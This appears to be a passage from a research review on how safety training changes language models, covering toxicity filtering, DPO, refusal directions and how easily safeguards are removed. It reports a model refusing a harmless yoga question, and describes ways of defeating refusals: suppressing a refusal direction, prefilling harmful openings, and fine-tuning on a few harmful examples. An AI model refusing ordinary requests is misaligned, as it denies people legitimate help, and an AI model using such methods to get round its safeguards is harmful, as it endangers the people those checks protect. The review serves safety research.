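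The likely cause is that toxicity classifiers react to words and dialects as well as to hostility. Among outputs of the strictly filtered model that scored as toxic, 30.2% contained the word "gay". People who read the highest-scoring outputs of the models with the strongest toxicity reduction judged most of them not to be toxic. A developer who relied on the automatic scores might have filtered more strictly and deleted more harmless text.

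These results are a strong argument against strict toxicity filters, but only a weak one for training behaviour instead. *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* found similar harm from methods that leave the pretraining data unchanged, such as fine-tuning on non-toxic text and using a toxicity classifier to guide the model as it writes. These methods made models worse at handling language used by minority groups. The paper attributes this to biased labels that correlate African-American English and mentions of minorities with toxicity. A developer who uses the same labels to train a model's behaviour will have the same problem.

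The results also don't carry over well to filters with narrow technical targets, because few harmless documents look like instructions for a weapon, whereas many contain rude words or mention a minority. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) removed information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. This reduced accuracy on a test of harmful capabilities by 33% relative to a random baseline, while preserving the model's beneficial capabilities. O'Brien and colleagues also found no general loss of capability.

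### Does a model have to know harm to avoid it?

Wu mainly argued that a model that has learned about something harmful can recognise it and respond well. Welbl and colleagues found some support for this, as their strictly filtered model was slightly worse than the unfiltered one at telling toxic text from harmless text. They trained a simple toxicity detector on the internal activity of their models and scored it on a measure that penalises both missed cases and false alarms, where 1 is perfect detection. The detector scored 0.78 with the unfiltered model and 0.73 with the strictly filtered one.

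*A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (Longpre and colleagues, 2023) reported a similar effect. According to *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025), Longpre's study found that filtering out toxic text made models less toxic but also worse at identifying toxicity. The filtered models also did worse on most kinds of question answering. Rathi and Radford list this study and *Safety Pretraining* (Maini and colleagues, 2025) among those in which less toxic training data made it harder to train models to respond well to toxic requests.

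One response is to keep the bad text but label it. In conditional training, a classifier scores each piece of pretraining text, and the developer adds a "good" or "bad" marker based on the score. The model learns to predict both kinds of text and to tell them apart. When people use the model, the developer puts the "good" marker in front of its output. In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (2023), Korbak and colleagues found that this worked better than filtering and four other training objectives.

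Conditional training needs labels for the whole corpus, so it takes about as much labelling as filtering. It is evidence that models can benefit from seeing harmful text, but not that safety training saves labelling work. The model also learns to write harmful text, and anyone who controls the marker could presumably ask for it.

### The experiment with toxic training data

Li and colleagues tested Wu's argument by adding toxic text to training data on purpose. They trained small models, each with about one billion parameters, on the same amount of clean text from C4 plus varying amounts of posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for its offensive content. The posts made up from 0% to 25% of the training data, in steps of five percentage points, and the researchers trained two models at each level.

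Training on more 4chan data made the models better at identifying toxic text. Up to a 20% share, it also made their output more toxic when nothing was done to reduce toxicity. The researchers tried several ways to reduce it, including an instruction to be respectful. Their main method was steering, which leaves the model's weights unchanged. As the model writes, steering shifts the activity of 30 attention heads, which are small components of the network, in a direction associated with non-toxic text. Stronger steering reduces toxicity more but can also damage the model's other abilities.

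The next table compares models trained on clean data with models whose training data was 10% toxic. Perspective API produces both toxicity scores, which run from 0 to 100. One score uses 3,000 prompts from ToxiGen, whose toxic prompts target 13 demographic groups. The other uses 3,000 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, the collection of sentence beginnings described earlier. Loss is measured on ordinary web text, and if it rises, the treatment has made the model worse at predicting text in general.

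| Training data and treatment | ToxiGen toxicity | RealToxicityPrompts toxicity | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean, untreated | 41.40 | 31.15 | 2.60 |
| Clean, instruction | 32.12 | 31.00 | 2.62 |
| Clean, weak steering | 36.30 | 24.83 | 2.63 |
| Clean, medium steering | 28.31 | 20.41 | 2.72 |
| Clean, strong steering | 19.82 | 13.33 | 2.88 |
| Clean, preference training | 38.86 | 29.67 | 2.71 |
| 10% toxic, untreated | 49.50 | 46.08 | 2.62 |
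| 10% toxic, instruction | 29.07 | 24.84 | 2.62 |
| 10% toxic, weak steering | 16.25 | 20.09 | 2.65 |
| 10% toxic, medium steering | 8.19 | 14.28 | 2.85 |
| 10% toxic, strong steering | 2.63 | 7.11 | 3.23 |
| 10% toxic, preference training | 27.45 | 13.02 | 2.73 |

The models trained on toxic data started out worse but ended up better after every treatment shown. Strong steering exaggerates the difference because it also damaged the toxic-data model more, raising its loss to 3.23, compared with 2.88 for the clean-data model. Comparing rows with similar loss is fairer. The toxic-data model with medium steering and the clean-data model with strong steering had almost the same loss, and the toxic-data model did far better on ToxiGen but slightly worse on RealToxicityPrompts. With weak steering, the toxic-data model beat the clean-data model with medium steering on both toxicity scores and on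 loss.

The rows for preference training, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers, are probably the most relevant to how developers train assistants. Preference training barely reduced the toxicity of the clean-data model, but after pretraining on 10% toxic data, it brought the RealToxicityPrompts score to less than half the clean-data result, at almost the same loss. Supervised fine-tuning benefited much less from the toxic data, as its ToxiGen score fell only from 39.27 with clean data to 37.62 with 10% toxic data.

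Li and colleagues also compared these methods with two labelled pretraining methods from Prabhumoye and colleagues. One added a toxicity score to each text, and the other added a sentence labelling it as toxic or non-toxic. Toxicity on ToxiGen fell to 22.02 with scores and 18.99 with sentences, but toxicity on RealToxicityPrompts was 28.32 and 30.09, close to that of the untreated clean-data model. Labelling toxic text therefore does not work equally well on every kind of prompt.

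Li and colleagues explain their results by how a model represents concepts. Researchers often treat a concept as a direction in the space of a model's internal activity. A model has more concepts than dimensions to put them in, so some directions have to overlap. The paper measures the entanglement of a concept as its largest overlap with any other:

Entanglement of concept i = the largest value of |vᵢ · vⱼ| over all other concepts j

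Here vᵢ and vⱼ are directions of length one. The result is 0 if the concept's direction is at right angles to all the others, and 1 if it lies along the same line as one of them. If toxicity had an entanglement of 0.9 with informal speech, pushing the model away from toxicity would push it away from informal speech almost as strongly. At 0.1, the developer could suppress toxicity and leave informal speech nearly unchanged.

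To see whether more data reduces entanglement, the researchers trained a tiny model that had to fit 12 features into four dimensions. Features with few examples in the training data had directions that overlapped heavily with those of other features. Adding examples of these rare features sharply reduced the overlap. By analogy, a model that has seen very little toxic text may have a representation of toxicity that overlaps with those of harmless concepts.

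The larger models give only indirect evidence that training on toxic data makes the concept of toxicity less entangled. Simple classifiers that read the activity of individual attention heads detected toxic text more accurately in a model trained with 25% 4chan data than in the clean-data model. The average difference was only about one percentage point, but the model trained with 4chan data had more heads that gave especially accurate classifiers, and steering uses those heads. This shows that the model represented toxicity more clearly, but it doesn't directly show that the concept was less entangled.

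Another limit of the experiment is that the toxic-data models saw more text overall, because the researchers added toxic text to a fixed amount of clean text. Toxicity after steering also began to rise again when toxic data made up more than 10% of the training data. Li and colleagues advise developers to find the right amount by experiment and don't recommend going as high as 25%.

An automated attack that searches for prompts likely to produce harmful output succeeded about 80% of the time against both models without steering. With strong steering, it succeeded on 46% of prompts against the clean-data model and 38.5% against the toxic-data model. The difference is 15 prompts out of 200 and could be partly due to chance. If a developer published the toxic-data model's weights, users could leave out the steering and have the more toxic of the two models.

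### Why refusal training worked better on a filtered model

Rathi and Radford found that filtering out medicine, their harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject, made it easier to train a model to refuse questions about it, although the results on toxicity suggest that filtering should make this harder. They fine-tuned their 1.8-billion-parameter chat models to refuse health questions while answering ordinary requests, then tested them on new questions of both kinds. They repeated the training three times.

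The result depended on how the pretraining data was filtered. The most thorough method replaced each medical token with a blank placeholder. After refusal training, the model filtered this way refused health questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, with no notable increase in refusals of ordinary requests. For a second model, medical tokens stayed in the pretraining input, but the model did not learn to predict them. It refused health questions slightly less often than the unfiltered model. A third model, trained without whole documents that a classifier had flagged as medical, did worst. It had trouble telling the two kinds of request apart and refused ordinary requests almost as often as health questions.

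Rathi and Radford propose that refusal was easy for the first model because it only had to separate familiar tokens from unfamiliar ones. It had never seen most medical vocabulary, so a health question looked unlike anything else. Toxic text such as an insult, however, can consist entirely of common words that a model trained on clean text will have seen in harmless sentences. To recognise the insult, the model has to understand how the words are being used, which toxic training data helps it learn.

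This would also explain the other two models. The second had read medical words in pretraining, so they were not entirely new to it. The third had probably seen many of them too, because medical words also appear in documents that are not mainly about medicine. By Rathi and Radford's classifier, only about 23% of documents contained no medical tokens. Medicine would have been too unfamiliar for the third model to understand, but not strange enough to stand out. The researchers did not test this last point, but it fits their explanation.

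The two sets of results are therefore compatible. Wu's argument holds up fairly well for offensive language, which a model has to recognise from meaning and context, but much less well for technical knowledge with its own vocabulary. Wu also predicted that in better models filtering would become less effective and fine-tuning more effective. The first prediction has so far failed for medicine, where Rathi and Radford found that filtering worked better in larger models, although all their models were small by current standards. The second agrees with Solaiman and Dennison's findings in GPT-3.

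A model that had learned to refuse unfamiliar vocabulary might also refuse a harmless question about an obscure craft or a little-known language. Rathi and Radford's test would not have revealed this problem, because the ordinary requests in it were about common subjects.

A model trained on filtered data would also be a poor basis for finer distinctions. Rathi and Radford tested whether simple classifiers could use the internal activity of very small models to tell neurology texts from infectious disease texts. The classifiers did substantially worse with models trained on token-filtered data than with models trained on unfiltered data, even though they could tell medical from non-medical text about equally well with both. A developer who wanted a model to help neurologists but refuse some questions about infectious disease would probably have to leave a good deal of medicine in the training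 data.

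## What does training to avoid harm change inside the model?

In theory, preference training makes harmful outputs less likely without making any of them impossible. Experiments on models' internals are mostly consistent with this, finding that safety training leaves much of what a model learned in pretraining intact but changes when the model uses it. It is less clear how training does this. The first explanations traced the change to a few neurons or a single signal and were too simple.

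### The objective of preference training

A developer who trains a model on human preferences wants its outputs to earn a high reward, but also wants it to stay close to the starting model. The reward model is accurate only for text like the examples it learned from, and a language model trained on reward alone may end up repeating a few high-scoring answers. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, state the usual compromise as a formula. For a prompt x, the developer looks for the model π that maximises

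J(π) = Σ π(y|x) · r(x, y) − β · Σ π(y|x) · log[π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)]

The sums run over all possible outputs y. The trained model gives an output the probability π(y|x), the starting model gives it π_ref(y|x), and the output's reward is r(x, y). The first sum is the average reward. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the trained model's probabilities have moved from the starting model's and is zero when the two are identical. The number β sets how heavily this divergence is penalized.

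Finding the best π takes a few steps. Since r is the same as β · log exp(r/β), both sums fit into one:

J(π) = −β · Σ π(y|x) · log[π(y|x) / (π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β))]

The expression in the inner brackets is not yet a set of probabilities, because it does not add up to one over all outputs. Dividing it by its total, Z(x), fixes that:

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

J(π) then becomes β · log Z(x) minus β times the divergence between π and π*. Z(x) does not depend on π, and a divergence is never negative, so J is highest when the divergence is zero, which is when π equals π*.

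So the ideal trained model is the starting model with each output's probability multiplied by exp(r/β) and then rescaled. This factor is tiny for an output with a very low reward, but never zero. *Autoregressive Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) states the assumption that the starting model gives every output a probability above zero, as language models normally do. Under that assumption, the ideal trained model also gives every output a probability above zero.

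Suppose the starting model answers a dangerous question harmfully with probability 0.2 and otherwise refuses. The odds of a harmful answer are 0.2 ÷ 0.8, or 0.25. If a refusal earns one more point of reward than a harmful answer and β is 0.1, the reward gap divided by β is 10. Training then multiplies the odds by exp(−10), or about 0.000045, which leaves about 11 harmful answers per million. Halving β would reduce the odds to about five in ten billion.

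If the text around the question makes the starting model more likely to answer harmfully, and the reward gap stays the same, the trained model's odds of answering harmfully rise by the same factor as the starting model's. A context that multiplied those odds by about 88,000 would bring the trained model to even odds. In that context, the starting model would favour the harmful answer by about 22,000 to 1. A model can be that certain about text, for example when predicting the next words halfway through a famous quotation.

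Real training departs from this ideal. It stops before it reaches the optimum, and the reward model makes mistakes, perhaps especially in the unusual contexts that raise the starting odds. Training also covers only some prompts, and the formula does not predict how the network will generalise to others. The starting model has usually been trained on demonstrations, including refusals, normally without a penalty for moving away from the base model. Developers also choose β by its results. *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) found with two series of models that a weaker penalty generally improved performance, up to a point.

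Rafailov and colleagues also rearranged the formula to get a simpler training method, direct preference optimisation (DPO). Solving for r gives the reward in terms of the two models' probabilities and Z(x), and Z(x) cancels out in a comparison of two answers to the same prompt. A developer can therefore train directly on pairs of better and worse answers, without a separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues describe the task as selecting behaviour from a model's wide knowledge. For example, they write that a model should be aware of a misconception that half of all people hold, without asserting it half the time.

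The formula describes only a model's outputs. A network could produce the same refusals whether it has lost the relevant knowledge or only stopped using it, so telling which has happened requires examining the network's internals.

### The wrapper

Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, studied fine-tuning on tasks so simple that they knew exactly what the model had learned beforehand. In one experiment, a small model learned to count letters in a string. During pretraining, it had to count the letter a in almost every example and the letter b in only one in a thousand. They then fine-tuned it to count b, using strings that always contained exactly one more b than a. The model could get every answer right by counting a, as before, and adding one.

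Fine-tuning appeared to leave the model's old skill of counting a's in place and add a small adjustment on top, which Jain and colleagues called a "wrapper". They fine-tuned the model at a low learning rate, which keeps each update to the weights small, and then removed between 5 and 15 neurons, the individual units of the network. The model went back to counting a's and became worse at the new task. A probe, a simple classifier trained on a model's internal activity, could also still recover the number of a's.

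They tested the idea on something closer to safety training, using small models that wrote simple English stories. They pretrained the models to include features such as foreshadowing and plot twists, then fine-tuned them in three different ways to stop writing twists. After each method, probes could still detect information about twists in the models' middle layers, and brief retraining brought the twists back faster than it taught them to a model that had never seen any.

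The result depends partly on the learning rate. The old counting skill remained almost intact at a hundredth of the pretraining rate, but at a tenth, probes detected some loss when the old skill was only a shortcut for the new task. Jain and colleagues note that low rates are common in practice.

Their definition of a capability is also weaker than the one based on competent elicitation, because it requires only that a simple readout from one of the model's layers gives the right answer, whether or not the model uses that information. Barez and colleagues caution against concluding too much from the mere presence of information in a network. A model may need to recognise plot twists to avoid them, so some of the information the probes found could be part of how the model avoids twists. The quick return of the twists is therefore stronger evidence than the probes.

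### How a model avoids toxic language

In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) looked for the same kind of survival after preference training on ordinary language, using GPT-2 Medium, an early OpenAI model with 355 million parameters. Each neuron adds a fixed vector, or list of numbers, to the model's running internal state, in proportion to how active the neuron is. Some of these vectors make insults and swear words more likely. Lee and colleagues found them by training a probe to detect toxic comments and picking the 128 vectors closest in direction to the probe's own vector.

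The researchers then trained the model with DPO on pairs of toxic and non-toxic continuations. On 1,199 prompts known to provoke extremely toxic text, its average toxicity score fell from 0.453 to 0.208, with little loss in the quality of its writing. Training hardly changed any of the model's weights, including the toxic vectors. But tiny changes across many layers together shifted the model's internal state so that it activated the toxic neurons less. When they made seven of these neurons easier to activate, the toxicity score rose to 0.458, slightly above its level before training.

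Lee and colleagues concluded that DPO had bypassed the toxic capability without removing it. The change they describe differs from the wrapper, which was usually concentrated in a few neurons or layers. They suggest that DPO's divergence penalty explains the difference, because it favors small changes throughout the model. Ordinary fine-tuning has no such penalty and can make large changes in one place.

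Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024) corrected part of this account in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, which repeated the experiment with GPT-2 Medium and three newer models. To measure how much the toxic neurons mattered, they ran each original model with chosen neurons set to their average activity after DPO. The toxicity scores below run from 0 to 1 and come from a different classifier than the one Lee and colleagues used.

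| Model | Original | After DPO | Only the 256 most toxic neurons reset | Four large groups of neurons reset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.545 | 0.210 | 0.465 | 0.139 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.496 | 0.241 | 0.488 | 0.278 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.488 | 0.245 | 0.482 | 0.260 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.507 | 0.191 | 0.455 | 0.138 |

The most toxic neurons accounted for about 24% of DPO's effect in GPT-2 Medium, but only about 3% in Llama and 2.5% in Gemma. Most of the effect came from slight shifts in neurons throughout the network. Between 52% and 58% of the neurons moved away from toxicity and the rest moved towards it, leaving a net reduction. The four groups in the last column contain only neurons that moved away, either because they promote toxic language and became less active or because they suppress it and became more active. Resetting all four groups reduced toxicity more than DPO did in two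 models and nearly as much in the other two, though it slightly lowered one measure of text quality.

The broader finding still held. The vectors were almost identical before and after training, and the researchers describe the harmful capabilities as "merely thinly masked". They suspect this is a side effect of preserving the model's language ability, which is what the divergence penalty is for. A developer who wanted a more thorough change could lower β, but would risk damaging the rest of the model.

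Toxic language is a matter of style, and factual knowledge could behave differently. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, 2025) compared base models with their post-trained versions and found that post-training did not change where the models stored factual knowledge, although it adapted how they represented that knowledge and added some new representations. The direction in the models' internal activity that corresponds to truthfulness also stayed much the same, but the direction that corresponds to refusal changed. Post-training seems to preserve most of what a model knows while adding something new that controls refusal.

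### Is refusal a single signal?

The mechanism behind refusal looked surprisingly simple at first. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) studied 13 open-weight chat models with between 1.8 and 72 billion parameters. In each model, they found a single direction in the internal activity that separated harmful from harmless instructions and seemed to control refusal. Normally, the models refused nearly all of 100 harmful instructions. When the researchers suppressed the direction, the models refused much less often and gave more unsafe answers. When they strengthened it, the models refused harmless requests, including one for the health benefits of yoga, which a model declined on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.

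The researchers also made the suppression permanent and tested some of the models on 159 harmful requests. Three Qwen models gave harmful answers to between 78% and 84% of them. Three Llama-2 models did so for only 4% to 23% with their usual system prompt, standing instructions that included safety guidelines, but for 61% to 80% without it. The change left the models' other abilities largely intact. It gave them no examples of harmful text to learn from, so the models must already have been able to produce most of these answers.

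The Llama-2 results suggest that refusal does not depend entirely on one direction, and later studies support this. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) found families of directions that control refusal, spanning up to five dimensions in every model it tested. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, compared 11 categories of refusal, including harmful requests, requests with missing information and requests for things a model cannot do. Each category had its own direction, and the similarity between two directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6, where 1 would mean the same direction.

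Even so, strengthening any of these directions had almost the same effect: the model refused more requests, both harmful and harmless. Joad and colleagues compare this to a single control knob. The choice of direction mainly affected how the model refused, for example by citing a policy or by asking for more detail. Suppressing the direction for safety refusals largely stopped those refusals, but the model still declined roughly 30% to 50% of requests in categories unrelated to safety. The researchers then broke the model's activity down into smaller features and found a core set shared by many kinds of refusal, along with features specific to a topic or style. The original result therefore still shows how easily someone can switch off safety refusals, but it doesn't fully explain how refusal works.

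A model can also recognise that a request is harmful without refusing it. According to *Minionese* (2026), Zhao and colleagues showed in 2025 that harmfulness and refusal have separate directions inside the model, and that attacks on refusal can leave the harmfulness direction intact. In *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing*, Tian, Li and colleagues (2026) found the same separation after fine-tuning three models on 300 harmful examples. The models then complied with at least 97% of harmful requests in one test, but a probe could still distinguish harmful from harmless requests almost perfectly, scoring above 0.97 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing. This shows that the models mainly lost the link between recognising harm and declining to help. It does not prove that the original safety mechanism survived, because the researchers trained new probes for the altered models.

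### The first few words

Safety training also affects some parts of an answer much more than others. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) compared the base and safety-trained versions of Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B. Given 330 harmful instructions, the safety-trained Llama model began 96.1% of its answers with "I cannot" or "I apologize", and the safety-trained Gemma model began 96.7% with "I am unable".

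These openings greatly reduced harmful answers even without safety training. The base models gave harmful answers to 68.6% and 85.4% of the instructions, but to only 2.1% and 1.0% when the researchers began each answer with a few words of apology. The pretraining data presumably contained enough refusals for the models to learn how they usually continue. Safety training could therefore achieve most of its effect just by making those first words more likely.

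Qi and colleagues measured the divergence between the base and safety-trained models at each token of harmful answers. It was much larger over the first few tokens than later on. Correspondingly, when the safety-trained models had to continue a harmful answer that was already under way, their rate of harmful output rose from near zero to over 50% as the text they were given grew longer. Qi and colleagues call this "shallow safety alignment".

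They trace it to the training data. People who write demonstrations do not normally begin a dangerous answer and then refuse halfway through. In reinforcement learning, a model that has learned to open with a refusal rarely produces a harmful opening, so it gets little practice at recovering from one.

The formula for preference training leads to a similar conclusion. If an answer opens harmfully and every way of finishing it earns the same low reward, the factor exp(r/β) is the same for every continuation and cancels out. The ideal trained model then continues exactly as the starting model would. It would continue differently only if changing course earned a higher reward, and a model would have to encounter such cases in training to learn from them.

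### Training meant to reach deeper

Qi and colleagues tried to supply those cases. They trained a model on answers that began harmfully and then turned into refusals. This made the model diverge more from the base model later in the answer and often made it harder to attack. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports a larger effect from a different method, which it compares with standard DPO. It measured how strongly training suppressed each token of 200 unsafe responses. Between the 20th and 100th tokens, average suppression across three models rose from 3.3 to 9.0. This is direct evidence of a deeper change in the models' outputs, but not of any loss of knowledge.

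A model can begin to refuse a harmful request and then produce harmful content anyway. Tian and colleagues found that a model damaged by harmful fine-tuning did this for 22 of 32 harmful requests to which it had initially given refusal a probability of at least 0.9. A developer who wants reliable refusals therefore has to train the whole refusal, not just its opening.

Developers can also move models beyond stock phrases by training them to reason about safety. Many recent models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and developers can train them to consider written safety principles in those steps. OpenAI's version is called deliberative alignment. The model learns the text of the company's safety policies and works out which ones apply to a request. In principle, this should help with unfamiliar requests, because the model can apply a rule instead of matching the request to refusals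 from its training.

*Internalizing Safety Understanding in Large Reasoning Models via Verification* (2026) gives some support for this. Its method trains a reasoning model only to check whether its own answers are safe. This model did somewhat worse than the models it was compared with on harmful requests similar to its training data, but resisted unfamiliar attacks better. It also kept its ability in mathematics and did not refuse too many harmless requests. With reinforcement learning added, it was the only model in the comparison to show any defence against an attack that plants compliant reasoning, so intermediate steps can evidently be attacked as well as used to improve safety.

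Li, Zhen and colleagues (2026), in *What Matters For Safety Alignment?*, compared 32 models using 56 attack techniques and found that the three safest were all reasoning models. They credit the models' reasoning and self-reflection. But different developers had trained the models in different ways, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of reasoning. Both studies also measured behaviour rather than changes inside the model. Reasoning may make a model more disposed to refuse while leaving its harmful knowledge as accessible as before.

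A developer could also improve the model's dispositions before post-training begins. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) does this by adding synthetic text to the pretraining data, and finds that pretraining of this kind and post-training complement each other. In the worked example, this would be like lowering the starting odds from 0.25, so that the same reward gap produced fewer harmful answers.

### Can behaviour really change if the knowledge remains?

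Describing safety training as a "wrapper" or "mask" can be misleading, because these words suggest that it changes only a model's surface. Safety training is meant to preserve most of what the model knows, so finding that knowledge intact does not show that the training failed. Small changes to a model can also have large effects. DPO more than halved GPT-2's toxicity score while barely changing any of its weights.

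*EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, reports that researchers have found localised components that control refusal in particular models, which supports the idea that some refusal behaviour is modular. But the survey cautions that this "does not show that safety as a whole is merely an appended filter". Safety training may also affect how a model phrases advice or handles an ambiguous request, which a test of refusals would miss.

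Some measurements show changes that extend beyond harmful requests. *MENTIS* (2026) compared models before and after preference training and found that the directions of their internal activity changed more on safe prompts than on unsafe ones in all four architectures tested. The opposite result would have been more likely if the training had only attached a filter for harmful requests. The paper does not claim that the changes on safe prompts cause the models' safer behaviour, and those changes might partly result from training in helpfulness.

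*SafeSteer* (2026) describes a more localised method of safety training. After this training, a model's internal activity on 300 general prompts overlapped almost entirely with the original model's. The comparison covered only the last layer and reduced its activity to two dimensions, so it could have missed some differences. Still, this result and the one from *MENTIS* suggest that how much safety training reorganises a model depends on the method.

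*DANGERLENS* (Yang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) compares a safety-trained model to a human expert who understands a dangerous procedure and acts safely. People don't usually consider a toxicologist's good conduct superficial just because the toxicologist still knows about poisons. The comparison supports treating a reliable disposition as a real change. It is weaker support for thinking the change will last, because a toxicologist's scruples, unlike a model's safe behavior, can't be switched off by adjusting one internal direction.

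Their experiment also shows that models that behave equally well can differ internally. They gave one copy of each of three sizes of Qwen1.5 model ordinary safety training on 1,000 examples. They trained another copy on 1,000 harmful answers first, then gave it the same safety training. Both copies gave almost no harmful answers on a standard test. They then translated the models' internal activity during these safe responses into words, and counted how many of the 20 most prominent words named a harmful goal or a means of achieving it.

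The copies that had earlier undergone harmful training had more such words on average at all three model sizes. The difference was small, at most about 0.1 words in 20 when averaged over the middle and later layers. But these copies also became harmful again more readily at first when the researchers resumed harmful training. A developer who tested only for refusals would have rated both copies equally safe.

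## How durable is trained avoidance?

A safety-trained model can start producing harmful text again in response to an unusual prompt or after further training. Theoretical work suggests that such a prompt will often exist, but it relies on assumptions that real models may not satisfy. The experiments on further training are more conclusive. They show that training on a few examples can remove most of a model's refusals, and that even harmless data can weaken them.

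### Is there always a prompt that works?

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023) proved a theorem about models with fixed weights in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*. They summarise it as showing that if a behaviour has any probability above zero, some prompt can bring it out, but the theorem itself is narrower.

They score each sentence for a behaviour such as politeness, from −1 (very bad) to 1 (very good). A model's score after a prompt is the average score of the next sentence it would write. They then split the model into a badly behaved component, P₋, and a well-behaved one, P₊:

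P(s) = α · P₋(s) + (1 − α) · P₊(s)

Here P(s) is the probability that the model writes the text s, and α is the weight of the bad component before the model receives a prompt. Successful safety training makes α very small. The theorem assumes that the bad component stays bad, with a score no higher than some negative number γ after every possible prompt. It also assumes that, after text written by the bad component, the two components' predictions for the next sentence differ by a Kullback–Leibler divergence of more than β on average, however long the text already is.

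Under these assumptions, for any small margin ε, some prompt brings the whole model's score below γ + ε. The prompt needs about this many sentences:

n = (log(1/α) + log(1/ε) + log 4) / β

To prove this, imagine the bad component writing a text one sentence at a time. By the definition of β, each sentence adds more than β on average to the logarithm of P₋(s)/P₊(s). After n sentences the average exceeds βn, so at least one text of that length must exceed it too. Using this text as the prompt multiplies the odds in favour of the bad component, which start at α/(1 − α), by P₋(s)/P₊(s). Wolf and colleagues then show that the gap between the score of the whole model and that of its bad component is at most

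2 · (1 − α)/α · P₊(s)/P₋(s)

If P₊(s)/P₋(s) is no more than αε/4, the gap is smaller than ε. A prompt of n sentences is long enough to achieve that.

Suppose α is one in a billion, β is 5 and ε is 0.1. The formula gives 4.9, so five sentences are enough. Making α another billion times smaller adds only about four more sentences. These values of α and β are within the ranges that Wolf and colleagues estimated for Llama models.

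Other safeguards lengthen the prompt a user needs to elicit harmful output, but they do not make such a prompt impossible. If the developer places standing instructions before the user's text, the length needed grows in proportion to the length of those instructions. If the system generates many replies and shows only the best, the extra length grows with the logarithm of the number of replies. With β at 5, choosing the best of 1,000 adds about 1.4 sentences. In a conversation, the model's refusals become part of the context and make later refusals more likely, so the user has to write more.

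In tests on Llama-2-13B's chat version, the estimated length was three sentences, close to the length at which the model's behaviour changed. The researchers could not isolate the model's true bad component, so they used a copy fine-tuned to show the unwanted trait. Their estimate of β was about five times higher for the chat model than for its base model. They conjecture that safety training may make a behaviour rarer but easier to single out with a prompt.

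Real models seem most likely to violate the assumption that the bad component stays bad whatever the prompt. For example, a model might write a harmful sentence one time in a thousand, regardless of what came before. Its harmful behaviour would have a probability above zero, but no prompt could make it more likely. A component that wrote mostly harmful sentences would give long harmful texts a far higher probability than this model does, so the component's weight α would have to shrink towards zero as the texts got longer, and the theorem would not apply. Training a model to return to refusing partway through a harmful answer makes it slightly more like this example.

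The theorem guarantees that a successful prompt exists, but that prompt may be longer than the system accepts. The theorem also covers only the model's next sentence and does not account for a separate output filter. Developers can therefore make a successful prompt hard to find or use, even if they cannot prove that none exists.

### Does a good model have to learn its corpus's harms?

Su, Kempe and Ullrich (2024), in *Mission Impossible*, start one stage earlier, with pretraining. They divide a prompt into a concept (its subject) and a query (how the request is worded). They assume that each prompt has a true distribution of answers, which the model learns to imitate during pretraining, and that the concept alone determines which answers are possible. They call a concept harmful if most of its true answers are harmful.

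They measure a model's error by total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that the model and the true distribution give to any set of answers. It runs from 0 to 1. If h is the share of prompts in the corpus with harmful concepts, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

average error on harmful prompts ≤ (training error + ϱ) / h

ϱ = √((KL(ρ‖π) + log(1/δ)) / 2n)

This is a PAC-Bayesian bound, which limits how much worse a trained model can do on new examples than on its training examples. The term ϱ is that limit, and it depends on how far training moves the distribution over possible models, from π to ρ. It shrinks as the number of training prompts, n, grows. The division by h follows from averaging, since if a tenth of all prompts are harmful, the error on those prompts can be at most ten times the overall error.

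For example, if the training error and ϱ are both 0.01 and h is 0.1, the average error on harmful prompts is at most 0.2. If 90% of the true answers to these prompts are harmful, the model must give harmful answers at least 70% of the time on average. But if h is 0.01, the bound rises to 2, which is useless because the error cannot exceed 1. The argument is therefore strongest for common harms such as abusive language, and may be uninformative for rare technical knowledge.

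This bound applies to a model before safety training. Su and colleagues also prove that an attacker will probably succeed after safety training unless the model's outputs are concentrated in an extremely safe region. Much of this conclusion depends on their assumptions that safety training leaves harmful answers possible and that rewording a request can shift the model's output probabilities by a given amount.

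The first assumption fits the formula for preference training, in which an output that starts with a probability above zero never reaches zero. Su and colleagues attribute this to the penalty that keeps the trained model close to the starting model. They propose changing the penalty for harmful prompts, so that it keeps the trained model close to the starting model's answer to a safer version of the prompt. In their tests, this reduced the average success rate of attacks from 42.0% to 37.0% on one benchmark and from 28.4% to 20.9% on another. Even so, most of the attacks that had worked before still worked.

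### How little training removes refusals?

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, measured how further training affects a safety-trained model's replies to harmful instructions. They tested OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, which customers could fine-tune through the company's service, and the 7-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2. They gave the models 330 harmful instructions in 11 categories before and after the further training. GPT-4 scored each reply from 1 to 5, and the table shows the share of replies that received the most harmful score. The starting rates vary because the models' standing instructions also varied.

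| Further training | GPT-3.5 Turbo, before | GPT-3.5 Turbo, after | Llama 2, before | Llama 2, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 harmful examples | 1.8% | 88.8% | 0.3% | 50.0% |
| 50 harmful examples | 1.8% | 87.0% | 0.3% | 80.3% |
| 100 harmful examples | 1.8% | 91.8% | 0.3% | 80.0% |
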